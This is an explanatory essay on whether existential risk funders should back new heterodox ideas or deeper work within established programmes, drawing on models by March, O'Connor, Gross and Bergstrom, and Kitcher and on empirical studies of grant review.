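# New ideas or deeper work: pluralism and depth in existential risk research

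## The choice between new ideas and deeper work

Existential risk research is the study of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its funders have limited money. In a typical case, a foundation must choose between renewing its grant to a group that has spent ten years modelling harvests after a nuclear war and spending the same money on an untested idea that most experts doubt. The group's next results will probably be useful and unsurprising. The new idea will probably fail, but if it succeeds, it could change what the rest of the field works on. Researchers make the same decision with their own time whenever they pick a topic.

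A *research programme* is a shared set of assumptions, questions and methods that a group develops over years. *Depth* is sustained, cumulative work within one programme. *Pluralism* is the deliberate support of several differing methods, assumptions or programmes at once. A big enough community could have both by running a dozen deep programmes side by side, but the existential risk community is small, so backing one more programme usually leaves less support for the existing ones. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about *marginal return*, which is what one more researcher or dollar adds to an approach.

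### The field and who pays for it

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A related term, *global catastrophic risk*, covers disasters that would kill a large share of humanity or badly reduce well-being across the world.

People worried about existential risk before the term existed. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues) traces this concern to the first nuclear weapons, the atomic scientists who warned about them and the mass protests that followed. Concern about climate change later introduced many more people to the idea of a global threat. In the 2000s and 2010s, academics and donors set up research institutes, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk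 at Cambridge. Two popular books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), brought the subject to a general audience.

The second half of the definition is a problem because people disagree about what humanity's potential is. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that this would put a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect many people would find this odd.

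*Existential risk studies* is the academic field concerned with existential risks of all kinds. Plenty of research on single threats happens outside this field. *AI safety*, for example, is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Its technical core is *alignment*, the work of making those systems pursue what people intend.

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions either existential or global catastrophic risk. They found 3,437 documents, grouped those that share references, and discarded irrelevant groups. This left ten clusters, on subjects such as AI, pandemics, climate change and food security. Output in these clusters rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The count includes papers that mention the terms only in passing, and it misses a much larger body of relevant research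 that never uses them. Most of the work comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small number of authors wrote many of the articles.

Funding is also concentrated. Cremer and Kemp, critics of the field, report that its institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, that billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share, and that some of these donors also hold advisory positions. If they are right, the foundation in the opening example matters more than a single funder would in a field like cancer research, because there are few other funders to try an idea it rejects.

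### Novelty, heterodoxy and variance

People who argue for "new ideas" often conflate novelty, heterodoxy and variance. An idea is *novel* if nobody has tried it before. It is *heterodox* if it conflicts with what most influential people in a field accept, and *orthodox* if they accept it, but neither term implies that the idea is right. An idea is *high-variance* if its possible results vary widely, usually because it will probably fail but has a small chance of a large success.

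Novelty, heterodoxy and high variance can each occur without the other two. The study by Jehn and colleagues was novel because nobody had done a systematic bibliometric study of this field before. But it used standard methods and challenged no doctrine, and a funder could have predicted that it would produce a moderately useful map of the literature. Homeopathy is heterodox because mainstream medicine rejects it, but the practice is about two centuries old, and almost any doctor could predict the result of another careful trial. An HIV vaccine trial is high-variance because the candidates keep failing but a success would save an enormous number of lives. Researchers have pursued such a vaccine since the 1980s with the full support of mainstream medicine, so the trial is neither novel nor heterodox.

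A foundation that looks for rare, large successes by funding whatever experts dislike will end up paying for many ideas that experts reject for good reason, such as homeopathy.

High variance isn't a reason to fund a project. The usual measure is *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-fifty chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2, the same as a project certain to produce 2 units. The first has far more variance but is no better on average. *Hits-based funding*, which means paying for many projects that may fail in the hope that a few large successes will outweigh the rest, makes sense only if the successes are large enough or common enough to make up for the failures.

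Whether a proposal seems heterodox also depends on which experts review it. Early existential risk research mostly assessed hazards such as nuclear war and dangerous AI one at a time. Critics want to split each risk into the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and their response. This challenges the founding approach of existential risk studies, but disaster researchers do it routinely.

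### Exploring, exploiting and searching widely

Suppose someone moves to a new town and finds a decent café on the second day. Going back there every lunchtime is *exploitation*, using the option that now looks best. Trying the other cafés is *exploration*, trying options to learn how good they are. Exploring leads to some bad lunches, and the newcomer benefits only at later meals, by using what they learned.

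March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, applied the same distinction to organisations. An organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments but gains little from them because it has "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". One that only exploits settles for an adequate option and never discovers better ones. Both activities draw on the same people and money, so more of one means less of the other.

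How far to look for new ideas is a separate question from whether to look for them at all. *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (Adrian Currie, 2019) distinguishes hot (wide) searches from cold (narrow) ones. A narrow search works methodically through ideas close to what one already expects to succeed, while a wide search jumps to ideas far from those expectations. Both can eventually cover the whole space of ideas, but in a different order.

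Currie argues that whether a wide search is riskier than a narrow one depends on how much researchers know about the space of possible answers. If they have good reason to think they are close to the right answer, switching to very different ideas wastes a lot of effort. If they have no idea where the good answers lie, sticking with their current ideas is also risky, and could be riskier than searching widely.

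Currie's example of a search that widened comes from palaeontology. For more than a century researchers divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups, and sorted newly found early fossils into one or the other. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed a broad set of anatomical features and placed the basic split elsewhere. Critics responded with an analysis that restored the old evolutionary tree, but by Baron's account the data supported it too weakly to decide between the two trees. Currie doesn't claim that the new tree is right, only that hypotheses about early dinosaurs no longer have to fit inside the old division.

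### Cautious people can make an adventurous group

None of this requires individuals to be adventurous. Currie borrows an example from the philosopher John Norton: nearly everyone guesses that 9 comes next in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, but other rules fit equally well. The next number is 11 if the rule is 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if the numbers are the decimal digits of 359/2645.

Three people might each be firmly convinced of a different one of these rules. Each gives the answer that looks most obvious to them, so nobody takes a leap, but together they still try 9, 11 and 2. The group's answers are diverse because its members have different starting points. Conversely, if bold researchers leap from idea to idea without recording what failed, others will repeat their failures and the community will learn little from their attempts.

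This somewhat reduces the conflict between pluralism and depth. A funder that wants wide coverage can fund several careful groups that start from different assumptions and let each work in depth, without having to seek out mavericks. But the differences between the groups have to last, and people who work together tend to converge.

March built a simulation of that convergence. In it, reality consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Fifty members of an organisation start with random beliefs about these facts, including some blanks, and the organisation's official view starts entirely blank. In each round, members who disagree with the official view may switch to it, while the official view shifts towards the majority opinion among members who are currently more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false.

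March ran each version of the simulation 80 times. Organisations whose members adopted the official view slowly ended up knowing more than those whose members adopted it fast, and the best results came when the official view itself updated quickly. An organisation can learn only from members who disagree with it, and fast conformity leaves few of them. The simulation is limited evidence about real science, because nobody in it runs experiments, and a real science has ways to discover an error even when everyone shares it. Existential risk research has fewer such ways than most fields, so the result probably applies better to it than to chemistry.

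### Kuhn's essential tension

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called an older form of this choice the "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. He presented the idea in 1959 at a University of Utah conference on how to identify scientific talent, shortly after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had frightened the United States into spending heavily on science education. Kuhn told the participants that normal research is a "highly convergent activity based firmly upon a settled consensus", and that almost none of it aims at revolution, even when the greatest scientists do it. This was nearly the opposite of the usual view at the time, which, as Nye (2016) recounts in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, was that creative scientists rid themselves of prejudice and practise "divergent thinking".

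In his account, novelty still arises from work within a tradition. Students learn from textbooks and worked examples which problems matter and how to solve them, then spend their careers solving puzzles within that tradition. Occasionally a result doesn't fit. The community questions its basic beliefs only when so many of these anomalies have accumulated that researchers can no longer ignore them. So a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast, though a traditionalist most of the time.

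Later historians have accepted more of what Kuhn said about tradition than of what he said about revolution. Nye describes decades of work on the history of chemistry that found gradual change where Kuhn saw sudden breaks, with old practices surviving alongside new ones. In the twentieth century, for example, Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken developed competing theories of how atoms bond, which had different premises and tools but turned out to complement each other. Both camps can use this history, since it suggests that patient work within a tradition can transform a science without a sudden break, and also that a community can be wise to keep two rival programmes going.

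### What each side claims

The case for new ideas starts from the fact that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no track record to show which programme is on the right lines. Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023), in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, argue that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any single approach, so the community should develop several. They add that constructive disagreement can produce ideas that no participant would have reached alone. Currie goes further and holds that the ordinary incentives of science discourage the wide searches this subject needs. On this view, consensus in a young field carries limited weight, because it may reflect who founded the field more than what anyone has discovered. March warns that people can become so good at an inferior method that a better one, at which they are still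 beginners, never seems worth learning. Missing a threat because nobody studied it could also do irreversible harm, which is far worse than wasting a grant on a failed project.

Defenders of depth reply that most untested ideas are wrong, and that the doubts of people who know a subject well are imperfect evidence of this. Hard problems take a long time to solve, and a researcher who changes approach every two years never acquires the skill to get past the easy part. A small community that splits itself among twenty approaches may leave too few people on each to produce anything. Kuhn's argument also supports this side, since he held that an anomaly is visible only to someone who knows exactly what the established theory predicts. If he was right, funding deeper work also helps produce the next good heterodox idea, which will tend to come from people who have mastered the orthodox one. Futerman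 and colleagues, who support pluralism, concede that it would take time and money from other uses, bring more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. For anyone who thinks that the most serious threats are close and already identified, the last of these drawbacks could be decisive.

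## Why research fields favour familiar work

How much extra support new ideas deserve depends partly on how many of them researchers would pursue anyway. If scientists already took about the right amount of risk, a foundation would gain little by paying them to take more. Most people who discuss the question think scientists take too little risk, but they disagree about whose fault it is. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies how science works, as hearing from researchers that funding agencies won't fund risky projects and from the agencies that researchers won't propose them.

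A familiar project here means one that the rest of the field expects to work, which may not be the one its author knows best. James Allison spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that dampens the immune response to cancer. By the mid-2000s, other immune treatments for cancer had done little good or caused serious harm, and drug companies had lost interest in the approach. Allison carried on with a small biotech company. His drug won approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that Allison took a risk by continuing with the same line of research.

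Riskier papers tend to receive more citations. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) sorted papers in biomedicine and chemistry by the chemical relationships they reported. According to a summary in *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021), papers that explored new chemistry received 52% more citations on average than papers that repeated known relationships, and papers that tested a new link between chemicals already studied received 30% more. But these averages cover only published papers, and riskier projects more often end with nothing to publish. The extra citations were probably too few to make up for that.

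Scientists nevertheless took more risk than they would have if they cared only about citations. Foster and his co-authors attribute this to ambition. Papers by winners of 137 scientific prizes used unusual strategies more often than ordinary papers did, so researchers who want to be remembered have more reason to take risks than those who want a secure job.

Credit for novel work also comes late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for papers whose reference lists combined journals that nobody had cited together before. These novel papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few citations or none. The successful ones took longer to gain recognition, and novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A hiring committee that counts citations from the last three years will therefore underrate some of the best novel papers.

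### Three changes in how scientists make a living

In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford blames three historical changes for the caution of modern research. He worries that scientists keep failing to think of theories that would explain their evidence as well as the accepted ones do.

The earliest of the three changes was professionalisation, in the middle of the nineteenth century. Before then, most people who did science lived on their own money, a patron's money or the income from another job. Even after professionalisation began, Charles Darwin was still a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel was a monk. Colleagues could ridicule an amateur's theory, but they couldn't take away his income. Once universities began to employ people to do research, a scientist's living depended on what other scientists thought of the work.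 Patrons had imposed restrictions too, but few knew enough to dictate theories or methods, and each had different whims, whereas professional opinion pushes everyone in the same direction.

Governments then began to fund research through grants for specific projects. In a 1945 report to President Truman, the engineer Vannevar Bush argued that the state should support science, and he based his case for what became the National Science Foundation on "the free play of free intellects". In the system that followed, scientists had to describe a project in advance and convince a panel of their peers that it was a good use of money. Stanford argues that professional scientists used to answer to their colleagues for results but could pursue them by any route, and that they now need their colleagues' approval before starting. This is his reply to the objection that, as Kuhn argued, most science has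 always been routine. In a survey of applicants to the foundation, two-thirds agreed that it was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research because such proposals rarely get good reviews. Applicants who believe this will play down whatever is unusual in their plans or choose a different project.

The third change is *big science*, the growth of large teams around expensive equipment. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of its students and junior researchers. These researchers, whom Kuhn considered the most likely source of new theories, spend longer working on someone else's programme. The median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the NIH's competitive awards in 1980 and less than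 17% in 2003.

The NIH figures show that biomedical researchers wait longer for independence, but not that younger researchers would have used it to pursue unorthodox ideas. Some evidence that job security matters comes from a study, reported by Musser, in which Dashun Wang and colleagues looked at 13,000 American academics before and after tenure. Mathematicians and economists published less after tenure, apparently because they branched out into new topics. Biologists and chemists, who mostly run laboratories, published as much as before or more. Stanford's argument would explain the difference, since tenure frees a mathematician to change topics, but a tenured biologist still has staff who need papers.

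Stanford's further claim, that science has become worse at conceiving new theories than it was two centuries ago, is harder to support. He concedes that modern scientific communities are larger, better connected and more diverse, and that nobody knows how to weigh these gains against the losses. His best evidence is that people who run the funding system also complain about it, and they have less reason to be bitter than rejected applicants. An acting director of the NIH said in 2009 that its reviews were very good at keeping out bad research but probably discouraged transformative research. But a former aide at the National Science Foundation made much the same complaint in 1979, so this testimony is better evidence that the problem is old than that it is getting worse.

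How far this applies to existential risk research is uncertain. If Cremer and Kemp are right that private philanthropists supply much of the field's money, government panels have less direct influence on it than on biology. But many of its researchers still want university jobs, and for those they need papers that their colleagues respect.

### How a field can become cautious without anyone choosing caution

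Stanford's three causes are pressures on research from outside. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, contrasts such external sources of conservatism with internal ones, which lie in how research itself produces new questions. The training of Kuhn's students, who learn from textbooks which problems matter, would be an internal source.

Cautious habits could also spread simply because cautious laboratories leave more successors. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, tested this with a simulation of 100 labs. At the start each lab is equally likely to be conservative or risky, and it never changes. A conservative lab's projects succeed with probability 0.8, and each success earns 1 unit of credit, meaning prestige, citations and whatever else advances a career. A success in a risky lab earns more, but each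 risky lab has its own success rate, which the program sets by drawing a random number *x* between 0 and 1 and computing

max(0, *cx*² − *f*).

The constants *c* and *f* control how high the drawn success rates are. With *c* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.02, the highest possible rate for a risky lab is 0.38, the average is about 0.116, and more than a fifth of risky labs never succeed. The average risky lab therefore matches a conservative one only if a success is worth about 6.9 units, because 0.116 × 6.9 is roughly 0.8.

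After each round of research, the program picks a random sample of labs and closes the oldest. It then picks another sample, and the lab with the most accumulated credit in that sample founds a new lab of the same type. This represents one of its students getting a job. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting and looked at which type survived.

Risky labs could take over even when they earned less on average than conservative ones. In one set of runs, *c* was 0.2 and a risky success was worth 10 units, so the average risky lab earned about 0.5 units per round against 0.8 for a conservative one, yet the two types took over equally often. When a risky success was worth nearly 16 units, which made the averages equal, risky labs took over every time.

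Risky labs won because new labs descend from the most successful labs, and the average payoff doesn't show how well those do. In the more generous setting, where *c* is 0.4, the average risky lab earns 0.58 per round if a risky success is worth 5 units. But about a third of risky labs earn more than a conservative lab does, and the best possible one earns 1.9. The most successful risky labs produce many students, who also take risks, while the failed ones produce none.

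For the same reason, fierce competition favoured risk-takers, which surprised O'Connor. Stanford had suggested that a shortage of jobs makes scientists cautious. In the simulation, bigger samples make competition fiercer, because a lab must beat more rivals before it can found another. Risky labs took over more often as the samples grew. O'Connor doesn't conclude that harsh job markets are good for bold science, since the simulation leaves out young researchers' need to publish something quickly. Individuals may also become more cautious while selection favours the few who don't. But Bergstrom, who used to advise graduate students to play safe, told Musser about one who was willing to take risks because the job market made failure almost certain anyway.

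O'Connor's main result is that risky science does better when students can inherit their supervisor's success. A student of an economist who builds models of household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein can't count on producing another theory of relativity. O'Connor varied the chance that a new risky lab keeps its parent's success rate instead of drawing a fresh one. When students always inherited the rate, the best risky labs multiplied until only those with high success rates were left, so their science was no longer so risky. When students drew afresh, those from the most successful risky labs did no better on average than those from any other risky lab. With a payment of 7 units and *c* at 0.2, conservative labs tended to win unless success passed from supervisor to student, in which case risky labs tended to win.

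Selection can favour risk-takers even when their students start from nothing, but a success must then bring a larger reward before risk-taking can spread. The runs in which risky labs won with payments near 16 units had no inheritance.

O'Connor presents the model as an account of how a field could become conservative, without claiming that any field did. The formula for success rates is arbitrary, and credit isn't the same as scientific value. The point about inheritance is still useful to funders of heterodox work, because it suggests that an unusual idea is more likely to outlive its inventor if the inventor turns it into methods others can learn. In that respect, long-run pluralism needs some depth in each programme it supports.

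### Rewards for results punish honest failure

Suppose two researchers have published nothing for three years. One spent the time on a difficult idea that didn't work, and the other did very little. A hiring committee at another university sees the same gap in both CVs.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that caution is nearly unavoidable because effort is hard to observe. A scientist's close colleagues may know who works hard, but careers depend on the wider scientific community, which sees only results. The community must therefore reward results to motivate work, and any such reward penalises scientists who tried something risky and failed.

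Their model gives each researcher two choices, how much effort to make (*e*) and how much risk to take (*r*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. A project produces something publishable with probability *e*(1 − *r*). In their main example the average value of a published result is *r*, so riskier projects fail more often but yield more when they work. Multiplying the two gives the average scientific output,

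*er*(1 − *r*),

which is highest at full effort and *r* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Effort costs the researcher 0.1*e*². Researchers also dislike gambling with their livelihoods, so a first unit of reward is worth more to them than a second.

If the community could see effort, it could give everyone who worked hard the same reward, whatever their results, and researchers could take the most productive level of risk without fear. This holds even if nobody can see how much risk they take, so hidden effort causes the problem.

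When effort is hidden, equal pay for everyone gives nobody a reason to work. The community therefore has to reward publication, which discourages risky research. It could offset this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but researchers' incomes and careers would then depend heavily on luck. Scientists largely set the rewards themselves, through hiring, promotion and honours. In the model, they prefer a milder scheme that leaves them better off but slows science. Output in the example falls to about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. An outside planner who cared mainly about discoveries could reach that maximum, but scientists would be worse off.

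So a community of sensible people could knowingly choose rules that make it too cautious. Gross and Bergstrom prove this only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the quality of the publication. For the more realistic case, where effort affects both, they offer a worked example and an argument that the same logic should hold. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each attempts a single project, whereas a real scientist can run a safe project alongside a risky one and rely on the safe one if the risky one fails. The model fits poorly where effort is easy to see, as in the huge teams that build particle accelerators.

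It may also fit a small field poorly. A foundation that funds a handful of existential risk groups and talks to them every month could learn who worked hard on an idea that failed, and could renew the grant anyway. The scientific community as a whole can't do this. Most researchers wouldn't want their effort monitored very closely. Bergstrom told Musser that scientists might take more risks if they billed their hours as lawyers do, but that he would hate to have his own hours counted.

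### AI tools and the choice of topics

If careers depend on output, anything that raises output will spread, regardless of how it affects the range of topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues examined this for AI in a 2026 *Nature* study, which Musser describes. They used a language model to search about 41 million papers for research that had used AI tools, including older machine-learning methods as well as recent chatbots. Scientists who used the tools published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and advanced faster in their careers. But the research done with AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Hao and colleagues think this happened because AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which tends to be where scientists have already done a lot of work.

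Energetic researchers may adopt new tools sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output. The narrowing is modest, and most of the papers are older than the AI systems that can carry out long research tasks by themselves, which might have different effects. The same pattern would still be a problem in existential risk research, because tools that work best with plentiful data would draw people towards climate change, which has huge datasets, rather than unprecedented threats, which have almost none.

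### Do reviewers mark novel proposals too low?

Low scores for novel proposals could mean that reviewers are prejudiced against new ideas, as many critics of peer review say. But the scores may also be right, because most untested ideas are wrong. To separate prejudice from good judgement, a researcher has to hold the quality of the work constant or find a method that doesn't require measuring it.

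Two older experiments that Stanford cites held the quality of the work constant. Resch and colleagues (2000) sent reviewers made-up studies of medical treatments. The reviewers rated a study more highly when it supported a conventional treatment than when it supported an unorthodox one, although the evidence was equally strong. Mahoney (1977) found that journal referees rated a manuscript, including its methods, more highly when it agreed with their presumed theoretical views. A reviewer who knows that a treatment is implausible has good reason to doubt a study that supports it. It is harder to justify marking down a paper's methods because of its conclusions. However, both experiments concerned finished studies, and a funder has to judge work that has not been done yet.

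Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues report the most careful test with real proposals in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran part of an American medical school's grant competition for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 evaluators from inside and outside the specialty and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who the applicants or other evaluators were, and the applicants didn't know who was scoring their proposals.

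Boudreau and colleagues found that the proposals that departed furthest from existing research got lower scores. Moderate novelty did not lower scores, and among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised them. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise lower, by up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, and the penalty for high novelty was similar. For comparison, scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in proposal quality and evaluator strictness.

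These patterns count against two common explanations. Evaluators who knew less about a topic gave higher scores on average. If scores were just noisy guesses at quality, those evaluators would have disagreed more but not been more generous. The scores also didn't look like the result of evaluators protecting their own interests. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws in work they understand well, and that people misjudge ideas outside the framework they know. But because they couldn't randomise how novel the proposals were, as they did with evaluators, their data can't exclude the possibility, which they acknowledge, that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

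Discussion among reviewers can strengthen the preference for familiar work. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in university grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then revise the original score. The researchers varied whether those other scores were higher or lower. Evaluators cut their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones, and seeing lower scores led them to look for weaknesses.

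The experimenters controlled which scores people saw, so differences between the proposals can't explain the lopsided reaction. The reaction might still be reasonable, since a low score may mean that someone has spotted a fatal flaw, while a high score seldom reflects an equally decisive discovery. Whatever the reason, the effect hurts proposals that divide reviewers, as those with a small chance of a large success often do. Franzoni and Stephan suspect that panels already focus on why a project might produce nothing and give too little attention to what it would be worth if it worked.

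The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 partly to counter the preference for familiar work by asking for bold proposals, but the council has had trouble doing so. Veugelers, Stephan and Wang applied the journal-combination measure of novelty to applicants' earlier papers, and found that people with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant than those without one. Luukkonen, who studied the council's reviews, concluded that reviewers inevitably judge a proposal against current knowledge, even when the funder has asked for work that goes beyond it. Bergstrom often quotes a council document that claimed major advances from 80% of the projects in a high-risk programme, which means that either the council defined "major advance" loosely or the projects weren't very risky. These findings don't show that the novel applicants whom the council rejected would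 have done better work than the winners, because nobody can observe the research they would have done with the money.

The same difficulty applies to the best-known story of reviewers rejecting a great idea. Katalin Karikó submitted more than 20 applications for research on synthetic messenger RNA, the molecule later used in the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19. Funders repeatedly turned her down, and in the 1990s the University of Pennsylvania moved her out of her faculty post. She met the immunologist Drew Weissman by chance at a photocopier and they began working together, with Weissman paying for some of the early work from a grant for something else. In 2005 they published a way to stop the immune system from attacking the molecule. When Karikó applied to the NIH in 2007 with a plan to treat strokes, reviewers still put her in the bottom half and complained about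 a lack of preliminary data.

Franzoni and colleagues use this story to argue for riskier funding, but they grant that the early rejections may have reflected a real weakness, since Karikó hadn't yet solved the immune problem. Moreover, people tell this story because the idea worked. Reviewers in the 1990s rejected many other proposals with the same comments, and most of those may have deserved it.

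Defenders of reviewers can also point to evidence on scientists who change fields. In another study that Musser describes, Wang and different colleagues examined 26 million papers. Just over 7% of papers by people established in a discipline were among its most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers, and papers did worse the further their authors had moved. Prejudice against unknown names doesn't explain this gap well, because young researchers, who are unknown everywhere, also did worse outside their own field. The newcomers' papers engaged less with what the field already knew, which suggests that reviewers who are wary of outsiders are often responding to a real weakness. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality here because they come from the same insiders whose taste is in dispute.

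A funder that asks reviewers whether a project will succeed can make poor choices even if their predictions are accurate. A panel that ranks proposals by their chance of success rather than their expected value will reject those that are unlikely to succeed, however valuable success would be.

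## How many researchers should try an unlikely approach

What a project adds depends on how many people are already trying the same approach, so a funder can score every proposal correctly by expected value and still fund the wrong set. The first group to test a doubtful idea could add much more than the twentieth group to test a promising one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave this problem its standard form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). His example is the chemists of 1787, who were choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 one morning, and an experiment at noon lowers it to 0.49. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, the whole profession switches sides as soon as the news spreads. None of them has reasoned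 badly, but a ruler who could assign chemists to theories would keep some on each, because the evidence is so evenly balanced.

Kitcher argues that a scientist who wants to find the truth personally has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false, even if working on it doesn't require believing it. A reason appears only when the scientist considers what everyone else is doing. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if it was unreasonable. He thinks the same of Joseph Priestley's long defence of phlogiston, although Priestley was wrong.

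### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers are working on a problem and know of two approaches. The favourite is sound with probability 0.7 and the alternative with probability 0.2. At most one is sound, so there is a 0.1 chance that neither is. Each researcher on a sound approach solves the problem with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Nobody succeeds with an unsound approach.

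If *n* people use a sound approach, the chance that they all fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times. The favourite therefore produces a solution with probability

0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ),

and the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.7 applies to the alternative. Adding the two gives the community's chance of success.

| Researchers on the favourite | Researchers on the alternative | Chance of a solution |
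|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.646 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.655 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.651 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.605 |

Some diversity helps, but an equal split is worse than no diversity at all. The tenth person on the favourite adds only about 0.019 to the chance of success, because if the approach is sound, one of the other nine will probably succeed anyway. The first person on the alternative adds 0.04. A second adds 0.032, which is still more than the 0.023 that a ninth person adds to the favourite. A third would add only 0.026, less than the 0.029 lost by taking the eighth person off the favourite, so the best split is eight and two. When returns diminish like this, a community does best by moving people until one more researcher would add about the same to either approach, which is known as equalising marginal returns.

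A researcher who thinks only about personally finding the answer has a 0.14 chance of doing so on the favourite and a 0.04 chance on the alternative. If all ten researchers think this way, they all choose the favourite, and the community's chance of finding the answer is 0.625.

The best split improves on this by only three percentage points, but the gain grows with the size of the field. With these numbers, the general formula in Kitcher's paper assigns half the researchers plus about 2.8 more to the favourite, however many there are. A field of a hundred should therefore split about 53 to 47. This raises its chance of success from 0.7 to almost 0.9, because about thirty people are enough to bring the favourite's chance close to its maximum. A field of six or fewer should put everyone on the favourite. Existential risk studies is closer in size to the small field, at least when it divides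 its people among many separate problems.

These figures assume that researchers on the same sound approach succeed or fail independently. But researchers who use the same methods and data often make the same mistakes. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that when similar projects have highly correlated risks, several teams are likely to make the same discovery. The tenth researcher on the favoured approach then adds even less, which strengthens the case for having someone try an unlikely one.

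### When two people achieve nothing

Now suppose an approach produces nothing with fewer than five people, perhaps because it needs several kinds of expertise. Ten people on the favourite still have a 0.625 chance of success. Moving two to the alternative lowers this to 0.583, because those two can't achieve anything. The only other split worth considering, five and five, gives 0.605, so it is best to keep all ten on the favourite.

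Adding one more researcher reverses the answer. Eleven people have a 0.640 chance of success if they all work on the favourite and 0.651 if six do and five try the alternative. A funder facing this kind of threshold should either fund the alternative well enough to reach it or not fund it at all, because a compromise such as a small exploratory grant is the worst choice.

Kitcher studied a smoother version, in which an approach gains little from its first few workers, improves quickly once it has a critical mass, and then levels off. If the community is big enough to bring both approaches to full strength, it should divide its workers between them. If it can't bring even one to full strength, everyone should work on the more promising approach. For communities between these sizes, dividing can still be best when the two approaches are about equally promising, even though neither then reaches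 full strength.

Supporters of pluralism and of depth can both accept all this. They could agree on how promising every idea is and still disagree about grants if one side thinks two people can make useful progress on a new idea and the other thinks it takes ten. Evidence about how past programmes fared when they were small would do more to settle this than further argument about the value of diversity.

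### Credit for being first

In Kitcher's story, the high-minded chemists all chose the likelier method for finding the structure of a molecule, and failed. The chemists in a neighbouring country were "ruthless egoists" who cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists choose it.

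Competition for a prize can divide researchers between approaches very well. If a researcher on a sound approach in the example succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.2, and all ten work on the favourite, each has a 0.07 chance of the prize, while someone who switches to the alternative has a 0.18 chance. Researchers switch until eight are on the favourite and two are on the alternative, at which point nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 0.898, almost the maximum of 0.9, compared with only 0.7 for ten truth-seekers who all stayed on the favourite.

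With the original numbers, the prize draws nobody away from the favourite. An equal share is worth 0.0625 to each of the ten people on it, while someone who left to work alone on the unlikely approach would have a 0.04 chance of winning. Nobody would want to leave until the favourite had eighteen people on it. Kitcher's optimistic result requires approaches whose chances of success rise quickly with a few workers, but a few workers add little to the chance of solving a hard problem that might take a large group decades.

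The problem is harder when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, because someone who switches to it alone can't accomplish anything. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who changes approach and takes the students along, which moves enough people at once. But Stanford complains that directors of large laboratories avoid strange ideas because their juniors' careers are at stake.

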